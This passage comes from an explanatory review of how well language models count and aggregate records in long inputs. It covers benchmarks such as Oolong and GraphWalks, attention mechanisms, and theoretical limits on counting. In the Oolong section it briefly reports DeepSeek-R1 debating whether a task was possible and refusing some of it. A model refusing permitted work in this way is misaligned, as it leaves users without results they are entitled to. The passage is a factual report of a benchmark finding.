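Dai and Fan call their test artificial and say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. A capacity of 50 therefore does not mean that a model can check only 50 expense claims. Across 24 models, they found a correlation of 0.74, after allowing for general ability, between counting capacity and the length of task a model can complete. The task lengths are estimates by the organisation METR, based on how long the tasks take people. But Dai and Fan found the correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it is uncertain whether capacity improves predictions of task length. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, task length rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600.

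Items in real lists usually differ from one another, and models usually count short lists of them correctly. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models counted the items in sequences of up to 20. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter model was right every time.

Counting becomes harder when the items are scattered through other text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid records of city scores in long passages and asked 12 models or pairs of related models how many records each passage contained. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20.

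Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The models listed the records one after another, which works because each record is different, so a written entry can be matched to its source. The benefit shrank as the text grew. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-4-E4B from 37% to 100%. With five records in 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33% to 43%.

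Shan and colleagues explain the decline with the same arithmetic that applies to complete lists. If the chance of missing each record rises to 2%, a model gets the total for 20 records right only 67% of the time. Landmarks let a model track its position, but it still has to find every item.

The kind of item also makes a difference. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four older models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, names, phone numbers or emojis, with no duplicates and nothing to exclude. The gap between the best and worst kinds was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 24 for Claude Sonnet 4. Tagging every item barely changed either gap, so neither is explained by trouble seeing where one item ends and the next begins. A trial count of customers' names may therefore be a poor guide to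 how well the same model will count chemicals.

Differences between kinds of item persisted even when models could run Python. Access to code is not enough if a model counts without running any or retypes the data incorrectly. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of writing code and running it separately on 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code but worked out the result itself instead of running it, the gain was 0.15 points, so nearly all the benefit came from running the program.

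For a log in which every failed login contains the words "Failed password", one line of Python can produce the total:

```
total = sum("Failed password" in line for line in open("auth.log"))
```

The program reads the file directly, which matters because a model can also drop items when it copies a long list. In Dai and Fan's copying test, Gemini 3.7 Flash began to drop blocks of 50 to 200 items once the sequence passed 420 items. If a model retypes a long list of repeated entries into a program, the program may return the wrong total because the retyped list is missing entries.

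A total also does not show which items a model missed. To identify the errors, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, had models mark each object they counted in an image. The researchers scored an object without a mark as omitted, a second mark on the same object as a duplicate, and a mark away from every object as a phantom.

| Model | Omitted per 100 objects | Duplicates per 100 objects | Phantoms per 100 objects |
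|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |

A misplaced mark can count as both an omission and a phantom, so Claude Sonnet 5's rates partly reflect imprecise pointing. Gemini 3.7 Flash pointed most precisely of the nine models tested. For every 100 objects, it marked 85.5 correctly and added 13.9 duplicates and phantoms. Averaged over the images, its total of 99.4 marks was almost exactly right, even though it missed about one object in seven.

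## Long-context benchmarks: from finding passages to using every record

Developers now offer context windows of a million tokens, and researchers have built many benchmarks to measure how well models use them. The benchmarks differ in how much of the input an answer depends on. The table gives a sample question for six kinds of test, ordered roughly from those that need a single sentence to those that need every record.

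| Kind of test | Benchmark | Sample question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden passage | Needle in a haystack | What is the code for the back door? | One sentence |
| One of several similar passages | MRCR | What was the sixth poem about otters? | Up to eight passages |
| Word frequencies | RULER | Which ten words are most common in this list? | Every word, but only roughly |
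| Graph search | GraphWalks | Which nodes are exactly two steps from node 3f? | Every link along the way |
| Database question | HoloBench | Which departments have more than ten employees? | Every row of the relevant kind |
| Labelling and tallying | Oolong | How many of these messages are spam? | Every record |

### Picking one passage out of eight

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) makes the search for a hidden passage harder by including several that look alike. Google researchers introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI later extended it. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. In the hardest version, the user makes the same request eight times, such as for a poem about otters, and gets a different poem each time. At the end, the user asks for one of them by number, such as the sixth. The rest of the conversation consists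 of similar pieces of writing, so the otter poems don't stand out by their style.

Retrieval of this kind is close to solved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on this version with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Each of these four scores is the model's best at any reasoning setting. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports MRCR scores of 100% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.4% for GPT-5.5.

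Even a perfect score leaves most of a complete check untested, because the model has to return only one numbered poem. To find the sixth poem, it must notice the first six, so overlooking the third would lead to a wrong answer. But it doesn't need the seventh or eighth, and it never has to confirm that there is no ninth. If every number from one to eight is equally likely, the average question depends on 4.5 poems, however long the conversation is.

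The poems are also easy to recognise, since each one follows a request for it. An expense claim that breaks a rule has no such label, so the model has to judge each claim. A miss rate too low to matter with eight items could also still cause omissions among hundreds of failed logins.

### Word frequencies

RULER (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines searches for hidden passages with tasks that draw on the whole input. In one task, the model gets a long shuffled list of words and has to name the ten most common. In the standard set-up, each of those ten occurs 30 times and every other word three times. Every word counts towards the answer, but the model can overlook many of them and still be right. If it registered only a third of the occurrences, it would find about ten of each common word and one of each of the rest, and would usually still name the right ten.

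*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for the leading models, meaning their scores are too high to tell the models apart. Bertsch and colleagues consider counts of frequent words only distantly related to real aggregation tasks. The wide gap between common and rare words is one reason to agree, since a single missed record can make an audit wrong.

### Graph searches that return a set

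In GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, the answer is a set, so a model can omit members or add wrong ones. The input is a long list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names. A very short list could be:

```
3f -> 9b
c2 -> e8
1a -> 3f
9b -> 4d
3f -> c2
c2 -> 4d
```

Suppose the question is which nodes are exactly two steps from 3f. The first step leads to 9b and c2, and the second leads from those to 4d and e8. If the model overlooks the link from 3f to c2, it still reaches 4d through 9b but misses e8, which gives a recall of 0.5 and a set F1 of 0.67. In a long list the next link can be anywhere, so the model has to search the entire input at every step, and missing one early link can remove many nodes from the answer.

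The answer still depends on only part of the input, because links between distant nodes don't affect it. Models do well on this task when the input is short. On inputs below 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scores 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scores 93%, according to AI Stats, a website that collects published results. On longer inputs, GPT-5.5 scores 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview scores 80.0%, according to LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*.

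Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which reports test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes GraphWalks. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 scored 79.4% with a million tokens of input and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%, averaged over five trials at the highest reasoning setting. A commenter on Hacker News's *System Card* page listed the same two figures and 74.3% for Mythos Preview. The scores are average F1, so the share of complete sets may be much lower, as it was on DeepSearchQA.

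Developers have since published little about such tasks. In its system cards for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a single long-context test, ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. ProgramBench is also the only long-context test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include MRCR but not GraphWalks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks, none of which is MRCR, GraphWalks or Oolong. A buyer who wants to know whether the newest models can use every record in a long input has to rely mostly on tests of earlier models.

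### Database questions in plain text

Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani built HoloBench (2024) from database tables. They turned the rows into sentences and the queries into ordinary questions, so a program could compute the right answers from the original tables. They could also separately vary the length of the text and the amount of relevant information in it. The amount of relevant information affected accuracy more than the length did.

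The kind of question mattered even more. Models found a maximum or minimum relatively easily, even in longer texts, but were noticeably less accurate when they had to combine many rows. This is likely because a maximum depends on a single row. If a model overlooks 20 of 200 salaries at random, it still has a 90% chance of seeing the highest one, but missing even one salary makes the total wrong.

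### How Oolong works

Oolong comes closest to a complete check, because many of its questions require a judgment on every record. Bertsch and colleagues built its main part, Oolong-synth, from ten existing collections of short texts with known labels. They include text messages that are spam or not, headlines sorted by topic, and film reviews that are positive or negative. Each record gets a date and a user number, but the model doesn't see its label. A miniature input could be:

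| Date | User | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | 182 | Running late, start without me |
| 9 June 2023 | 553 | You have won a £500 voucher! Call now |
| 21 November 2023 | 182 | FREE ringtones this week, text YES |
| 14 January 2024 | 182 | Did you feed the cat? |
| 2 February 2024 | 553 | Final notice: collect your cash prize |

The benchmark has three types of question: counting questions, such as how many messages are spam (three); user questions, such as which user has the most spam (user 553); and timeline questions, such as whether spam was more common before or after 1 January 2024 (before). The model must label the messages first for all three types, and must also match the labels with another column for user and timeline questions.

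The records are meant to be easy to label. Bertsch and colleagues removed every record that two weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both labelled wrongly. They also randomized the label proportions for each input, so a model can't do well by assuming that half the reviews are positive. The prompt gives the possible labels and the number of records, so the model doesn't have to count the records.

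The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, doubling at each step. Records average 39 tokens in the collection of short questions and 376 in the collection of film reviews, so an input of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 3,100 short questions or 320 reviews. At each length, the main test has 400 questions about 16 inputs.

A second part, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for several hours per episode. Fans had recorded every dice roll and every spell, and Bertsch and colleagues took the correct answers from these records. A typical question is how many times the players rolled dice in an episode. Others require a list, such as the last spell in each episode. The players joke, digress and sometimes revise what happened earlier, so the transcripts don't divide neatly into separate records.

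### How Oolong scores an answer

If the answer is a label, a date, a user or a comparison, it has to match exactly. For a number, the score is

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|,

where y is the true number and ŷ is the model's answer. If 40 messages are spam, an answer of 40 earns 1, 39 earns 0.75, 38 earns 0.56, 35 earns 0.24 and 30 earns 0.06. Answers that are too high lose points in the same way.

The formula uses the absolute error, so the same percentage error lowers the score more as the counts grow. Suppose a model always misses 2% of the spam. With 50 spam messages, it is off by one and scores 0.75, but with 500, it is off by ten and scores 0.06. Its score on such questions would fall sharply on longer inputs even though it handled each message just as well.

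Other questions are lenient. If 70% of the reviews are positive, a model can misjudge or skip many of them and still correctly name positive as the most common label. An Oolong average combines both kinds of question, so a score of 50 doesn't mean the model handled half the records correctly. Oolong-synth also has no questions that require a list of the matching records, so omissions and false inclusions can cancel out in its totals, as they did in the expense example.

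### The 2025 results

All the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested scored below 50 on Oolong-synth at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 63.2 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

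Scores on short inputs predicted scores on long ones poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 was 11 points behind GPT-5 at 8,000 tokens and slightly ahead of it at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at 8,000 tokens, but its score fell more than any other model's as the inputs grew. Timeline questions were consistently the hardest.

The transcripts gave similar results. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, and 36.5 on inputs of about 175,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the transcripts, with 60.1 and 47.9.

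### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation for the decline on longer inputs is that models mislabel a small share of the records and these mistakes accumulate. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano the same inputs with the correct label printed beside every record, so the models only had to find the right records and add them up. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. GPT-5 had lost 39 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, so labelling mistakes can explain only a small part of the decline. If such mistakes accumulated, the printed labels should also have helped more on longer inputs, but they did not do so consistently.

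Most of the difficulty was therefore in selecting and tallying the records. This agrees with the counting tests, in which models miscounted identical items that needed no judgment. It also means that a model's accuracy on single records predicts its totals poorly.

Some models failed because they reached their output limit. DeepSeek-R1 apparently tried to label every record in its reasoning before working out which ones the question was about. Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5-nano classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 60% of them, and 64% broke off mid-sentence. In 17% it debated whether the task was possible, and in 4% it refused. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-5-nano on single transcripts, so its scores of 12 to 14 on Oolong-synth mostly reflect an unworkable procedure.

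Gemini 2.5 Pro had a related problem. As inputs grew longer, it more often exceeded its output limit while reasoning, and Google's interface then returned nothing, which scores zero. At 256,000 tokens it did worse than random guessing. A filter against reciting training data also blocked some replies, because the film reviews are widely available online. These failures lower the average as much as wrong totals do, but they do less harm in practice because users notice a missing answer but can't see that a plausible number is wrong.

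Output limits have grown since then, but so have inputs. Anthropic's current limit leaves about 41 output tokens for each of 3,100 short questions, which is enough for a number and a label. If the input is a million tokens, which fits 24,000 or so questions, the limit leaves only five tokens for each. Researchers can also set much lower limits. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) allowed only 128 output tokens per Oolong question, too few to label even a moderately long list. A low score under such a limit is evidence only of how well the model does when it has to answer quickly.

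Bertsch and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano at low and high reasoning effort and found that higher effort helped on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, high effort did slightly worse on Oolong-synth. They suspect that extra effort makes the model more likely to write out a label for every record, which helps only as long as all the labels fit. They could not read the model's reasoning to confirm this, and they compared effort levels on only one small model. Still, the explanation is consistent with the results on short word lists, where models had ample room and a little reasoning removed most of the errors.

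### Newer results

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, does better than the 2025 models but still makes many mistakes. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested it at high reasoning effort on 50 Oolong-synth questions with inputs of 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when given each input whole. GPT-5 had scored 46% at that length. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described Oolong-synth as not yet saturated by leading models.

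Scores from different papers are hard to compare because input length affects them so much. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives GPT-5 a score of 59% for reading the whole input, but that is an average over 13 lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the 46 that GPT-5 scored at 128,000 tokens alone.

Repeated attempts at the same question often give different results. In *TrajLong* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78% on Oolong-synth over three attempts, but 91% when only the best attempt at each question counted. Many of its errors therefore did not recur on every attempt. Someone with a real log can't identify the best attempt without already knowing the answer, but disagreement between attempts is a useful warning of error.

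Pham and colleagues also wrote four tasks with inputs of similar size. In three, the model must return a complete set, and one missing or extra item makes the answer wrong. In the fourth, it must follow a chain of eight lookups through 320 records of program runs, where each result determines what to look for next. The table shows how often each model was completely right when it read the whole input.

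| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of eight lookups | 94% | 38% | 28% |
| Find all 5 of 160 people who meet every condition | 58% | 0% | 12% |
| Find all 15 of 700 memos that conflict with other memos | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Find all 5 pairs of equivalent programs among 200 | 44% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always completed the chain of lookups but failed on about half of the tasks that required a complete set. Its score of 91.5% on MRCR, where inputs were two to four times as long, would have been a poor guide to these results. The set tasks are also harder because many of the 160 people meet all conditions but one, and the evidence about each person is scattered over several documents. For example, someone who plans a single bus trip does not meet the condition of usually travelling by bus.

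GPT-5.6 Sol may well have found more than nine in ten of the people and memos, even though it often failed to return a complete set. If its misses are independent, a rate of 58% for complete sets of five requires at least a 90% chance of finding each item, and 44% for sets of 15 requires at least 95%.

### Could a program split the task?

One objection to Oolong-synth is that nobody needs to solve it in a single pass. A program could send each message to a model separately, store the labels and count them. The model would see only one record at a time, and the program would count without errors. On this view, Oolong tests models on a task they should not be given.

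Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would work, but reply that it would also work on many other tests. For example, a program could find a hidden sentence by asking the model about each sentence in turn. They argue that single-pass prompting is worth measuring because users seldom break a task into parts, and when they revise a prompt they tend to add context or instructions. Companies also encourage users to upload large files and ask questions about the whole. Finally, the game transcripts in Oolong-real can't be split into independent records as easily.

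The reply justifies the benchmark, but not the practice of pasting a long log into a prompt and asking for a total. Oolong shows that the answer is often wrong when someone does this, but it doesn't show the best result the same model can achieve. On the same 50 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 70% and 86% when it could use tools or further model calls to work through the input. The single-pass scores are a reason for an auditor to change the procedure before concluding that a model is unsuitable.

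Splitting by record works only if each record can be judged alone. In the memo task, one memo could state that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third that the teacher of Algebra 101 has that class on Friday afternoon. Each memo is unremarkable by itself, so if a program sent the 700 memos to a model separately, the model could not recognise any of the 15 conflicts.

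## Theory and model internals: how a transformer filters and counts

Most of the difficulty on Oolong came from selecting and tallying records. Researchers have traced both steps inside open models, mostly on lists of fewer than ten items. Theorists have also worked out what a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can count.

The numbers that each layer updates for a token form a vector. Each layer splits its attention among dozens of units called heads. A head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at every token it can draw on. The weight on token i is

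wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of these vectors. The better a key fits the query, the larger its weight. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights, which always add up to 1.

A model can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so if the list comes before the question, it processes every item without access to the condition that item must meet.

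### When the list comes first

Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied this case, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. One of their prompts lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and then asks for the fruit. The model finds it in four steps:

1. The early layers add general knowledge to each item. The vector for "peach" comes to encode that a peach is a fruit, although no question about fruit has appeared yet.
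2. After the question, at the last token before the answer, certain heads in the middle layers compute a query that encodes the condition "is a fruit".
3. These heads compare the query with the keys of all the items. The key for "peach" fits best and gets most of the weight.
4. The heads carry information about the peach to the last token, and later layers turn it into the answer.

Sharma and colleagues call these filter heads. To test whether the query carries the condition, they used activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. They saved the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a run with a different list and a question about vehicles. In 86% of trials, the model ranked the fruit in the second list above all the other items. They patched 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the model's total.

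In another test, they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 trials. The query therefore holds the condition, and the keys hold what each item is.

Filter heads select items by meaning. The heads that Sharma and colleagues identified using objects also selected people by profession in 84% of trials, but rhyming words in only 4%. They are therefore unlikely to explain the errors on the short word lists in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, where the rules were about letters.

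The filter heads also contribute little to counting, so the model must count largely by other means. On questions that the model had answered correctly, switching off the filter heads cut its accuracy at picking the one matching item to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when the same number of random heads were switched off. When the task was to count the matching items, accuracy without the filter heads was still 89.8%.

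### When the question comes first

When the question came before the list, inserting another query had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now checking each item as it appeared and storing the result in that item's own vectors, as a kind of match flag. They tested this in two ways.

They first erased the flags by replacing every item's vectors with those of the same word in a neutral text. The neutral vectors still encode that a peach is a fruit, but not that it is the answer. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last.

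They then put the flag on a wrong item. Suppose the question asks for the fruit and the wrong item is a phone. The researchers gave the phone vectors from a run in which it was the right answer, and gave every other item vectors from a run in which that item was a wrong answer. They also replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt with those from a run that asked for, say, the vehicle. When they replaced the end-of-prompt vectors in the early or middle layers, the model consistently chose the phone, which is neither a fruit nor a vehicle. When the question came last, the flag had almost no effect.

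The model can use both methods at once. Queries saved from question-first prompts still redirected the answer in 40% of question-last trials.

Llama 3.3 70B found the one matching item 99.3% of the time whether the question came before or after the list. These experiments therefore don't support advising an auditor to put the question first so that the model can judge each claim as it comes. The lists were also short, and the model never had to return every match.

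### A running count

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for the running count that a model stores as it goes through a list. Their tool, CountScope, copies one item's vectors into a short prompt that contains a single placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. If the model answers "four", the vectors encoded the number four.

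The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B and lists of one to nine fruits. When all the fruits were the same and the question came first, each item encoded its own position. The third apple, for example, gave "three". The probability of the right number was at least 0.94 up to the seventh item and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. When all the fruits were different, it fell to 0.26 by the sixth item. The commas were more reliable, at 0.90 or above throughout, and most of them encoded the position of the next item.

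This number works like a running counter. Suppose the researchers replace the vectors of the first two apples in a list of five with those of the last two apples in a list of six. The counter should then continue from six through the remaining three apples and reach nine. On a scale from 0 (the answer doesn't change) to 1 (it changes completely as predicted), this experiment scored 0.90 when the question came first. It scored only 0.16 when the question came last, so the evidence for a running counter is much weaker in that order.

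The counter can also reset. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple encoded a count of four instead of six. A single orange between the apples did not cause a reset. If larger models work the same way, a model reading a log in which bursts of failed logins alternate with long runs of successful ones could report the size of one burst instead of the total number of failures. Resets have not been a large problem on short lists. Hasani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 correctly answered 88% of questions about one kind of fruit on mixtures of up to nine fruits, where any interruption is brief.

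Accuracy fell far more when the researchers replaced some of the commas with other separators. Qwen2.5's accuracy on identical fruits dropped from 92% to 8%, though it was 97% with no separators at all. The model evidently used the commas as a shortcut when they were there, and miscounted when the separators were inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity also depended on the separator, possibly for a related reason.

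Putting the question before the list had no consistent effect on accuracy. When each fruit occurred once in the list and the question was about one kind, putting the question first raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to 89% but lowered Llama 3's from 100% to 78%.

Larger counts also became readable in later layers, with one to nine appearing between about layer 5 and layer 16 of a 28-layer model. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the number of layers limits how far a model can count. Nine numbers are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and Dai and Fan found models that counted to several hundred with reasoning turned off.

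### A count that does not reach the answer

A model can store the right count and still give a wrong answer. To choose a token, it scores each one in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final vector h with that token's row of numbers. The score of "7" is u₇·h, where u₇ is the row for "7". Suppose the count is stored along a direction c, so that a higher count moves h by s·c. This changes the score of "7" by s(u₇·c). If u₇ and c are at right angles, the change is zero, and the stored count has no effect on whether the model writes "7".

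*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) measured these angles in models from three families, with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. A linear formula could recover the count from the models' vectors almost perfectly. But the cosine of the angle between the formula's direction and the digit rows was at most 0.032, about what random directions would give.

Garcia then tried to repair the connection in Qwen3-8B, on prompts with counts from one to nine.

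| Change to the model | Correct when it must give a digit | Correct in a free reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrain part of the attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Read the count with the formula and force that digit | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The 83.1% also includes letter counting and addition. Retraining the digit rows helped only when the model had to answer with a digit, because other tokens still scored higher when it could reply freely. Retraining the attention helped in both cases, so the output rows were only part of the problem.

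The effect was much smaller on ordinary prose. When the prompts described scenes, recipes or news, the unchanged Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, and forcing the stored count into the answer raised this to 97.6%. A faulty connection to the output can therefore account for about nine percentage points of error on these prompts, and only for counts below ten.

A readable count is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Counting Circuits* (2026) criticises an earlier study of image models because, with simple artificial images, a linear formula can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed anything. Garcia reduced this risk by varying the length, spacing and distracting items in the main set of prompts. But Garcia's formula already explained 97.7% of the variance in the count at the first layer tested, so some of its success may come from the layout of the prompts.

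Studies of image models provide some independent support. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* tested models on pictures of Go boards and found that the quantity stayed readable well beyond the range of the training examples, where the models' answers failed.

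### Why an average loses the total

The attention formula itself creates a simpler difficulty. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all 100 lines of a log, ten of which are failed logins. Each failed login has a value of 1 and every other line has a value of 0, so the head's output is 10/100 = 0.100. Adding another failed login raises the count by one but the output by less than 0.01, to 11/101 ≈ 0.109.

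Twenty failed logins in 200 lines give the same output, 0.100, as ten in 100. To recover the total, the model must know the length of the log and multiply the output by it. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer without any information about position can't count at all when the input length varies, because writing the input twice leaves every average unchanged. Proportions also stay the same when the input is doubled, so attention can compute the share of logins that failed more easily than the number.

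Perfect filtering doesn't help with counting either. If a head splits all its weight equally among the ten failed logins, each gets a weight of 1/10. Each has a value of 1, so the average is 1. With 11 failed logins, the average is still 1. This may be one reason filter heads matter so much for finding an item and so little for counting.

The differences also shrink as the input grows. For 1,000 failed logins in 10,000 lines the proportion is 0.10000, and for 1,001 in 10,001 it is about 0.10009. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, and both proportions round to 0.1001 in that format. If the model had only this number to work from, it would have to give the same answer for both logs.

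Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Transformers Need Glasses!* (2024). Under certain assumptions about how a model encodes position, the final vectors for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer. With limited precision, they eventually become identical. However, the proof covers particular pairs of inputs, and a real model has many heads that can weight the same text differently.

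### What a transformer can count in one pass

Yehudai and colleagues study when a transformer can report how often a given token occurs. The answer depends on the input length n, the number of different tokens m, and the number of entries d in each token's vector.

If d is at least as large as m, every kind of token can have its own entry in the vector, and one layer with one head is enough to count them. For example, apple could be (1, 0, 0), pear (0, 1, 0) and fig (0, 0, 1). The average for the list "apple, pear, apple, fig" is then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying it by the list's length, four, gives (2, 1, 1), the count of each fruit.

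If d is smaller than m, the kinds have to share entries. In two dimensions, the three fruits could be arrows at 120 degrees to one another. A list with one of each fruit and a list with two of each then both add up to (0, 0), so the counts can't be recovered from the sum. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, this method makes errors of at least the order of √n on some inputs.

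A different method still works when d is small. The head puts its weight only on copies of the token being counted. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and a marker on one of them lets the model read off that weight. The next part of the layer, a small neural network, has to turn 1/c back into c. This gets harder as c grows, because the weights for neighboring counts get closer together. They are 0.100 and 0.091 for 10 and 11 copies, but differ by only about one millionth for 1,000 and 1,001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of this network must grow in proportion to n.

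They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the method. Take the two tokens whose vectors are closest together. Write N copies of the first, or N copies of the second, and end both lists with the first. The right counts of the first token differ by N, but the two inputs look almost the same to the model. If the model can amplify small differences only so much, it must be wrong on at least one of them, by at least

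N/2 − (HK₁K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1).

Here H is the number of heads per layer, L is the number of layers, K₁ and K₂ limit how much each part of a layer can amplify a difference, and R is the greatest length of a token's vector. As m grows with everything else fixed, the two nearest tokens get closer together and the minimum error approaches N/2.

This limit barely constrains a model of realistic size. Qwen3-8B has about 152,000 tokens, vectors with 4,096 entries and 36 layers, which makes m^(1/d) − 1 about 0.0029. If HK₁K₂ and R were both 1, the formula would rule out perfect counting only for N above about 690. Raising HK₁K₂ to 2 would raise that threshold to 47 trillion. The theorem shows that no fixed model of this kind can count over an unlimited vocabulary, but it does not explain why a particular model fails at 50 items.

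| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One layer can count exactly if d ≥ m | Proof |
| One layer can still count a chosen token if d < m, with a network whose width grows with n | Proof |
| With d, weights and layers fixed, some inputs cause large errors once m is large enough | Proof |
| Accuracy declines in training as m grows beyond d | Experiments with small models |
| Counting gets worse on longer lists | Experiments with four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters |

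In the training experiments, vectors had 16, 32 or 64 entries. Errors grew with the number of different tokens until the models did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. Models trained on lists of 50 tokens also failed badly on lists of up to 400, so they had not learned a general way to count.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) studied this second failure in several kinds of network. Traditional recurrent networks, which carry one state forward from token to token, easily learned to count beyond the lengths they were trained on. Transformers had to rely on their position encodings to do this. A transformer may therefore have the capacity for a longer count but not have learned a procedure that extends to it.

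These results concern models that must give the number immediately. A model that writes intermediate steps runs through all its layers again for every token and can read what it has already written. A program adds one for each match. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers of the same design to count chosen letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. The one that first wrote out each occurrence was right 95% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that answered directly.

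Written steps do not guarantee a correct answer, however. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B reason step by step, it still failed on longer lists. It often wrote as if it had run code, or lost track of its position in the list and added tokens that were not in the input.

### From wrong totals to missing items

The theorems are about totals, and a model can list every failed login without knowing how many there are. But averaging could also cause a model to miss items. If a matching line gets 1,000 times as much weight as any other line, a single match among 99 other lines gets 91% of the attention. Among 99,999 other lines, it gets 1%, and its information is mixed with far more from irrelevant lines. To keep its 91%, the match would need about a million times as much weight as any other line. A head that singles out matches well in a short list may therefore fail in a long one.

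Shan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about omissions. They examined how Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B count records of city scores scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered without reasoning, the attention heads most involved spread their attention over most of the records at once. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier using a record's vectors could identify its position among the records, such as sixth or seventh, only 46% of the time.

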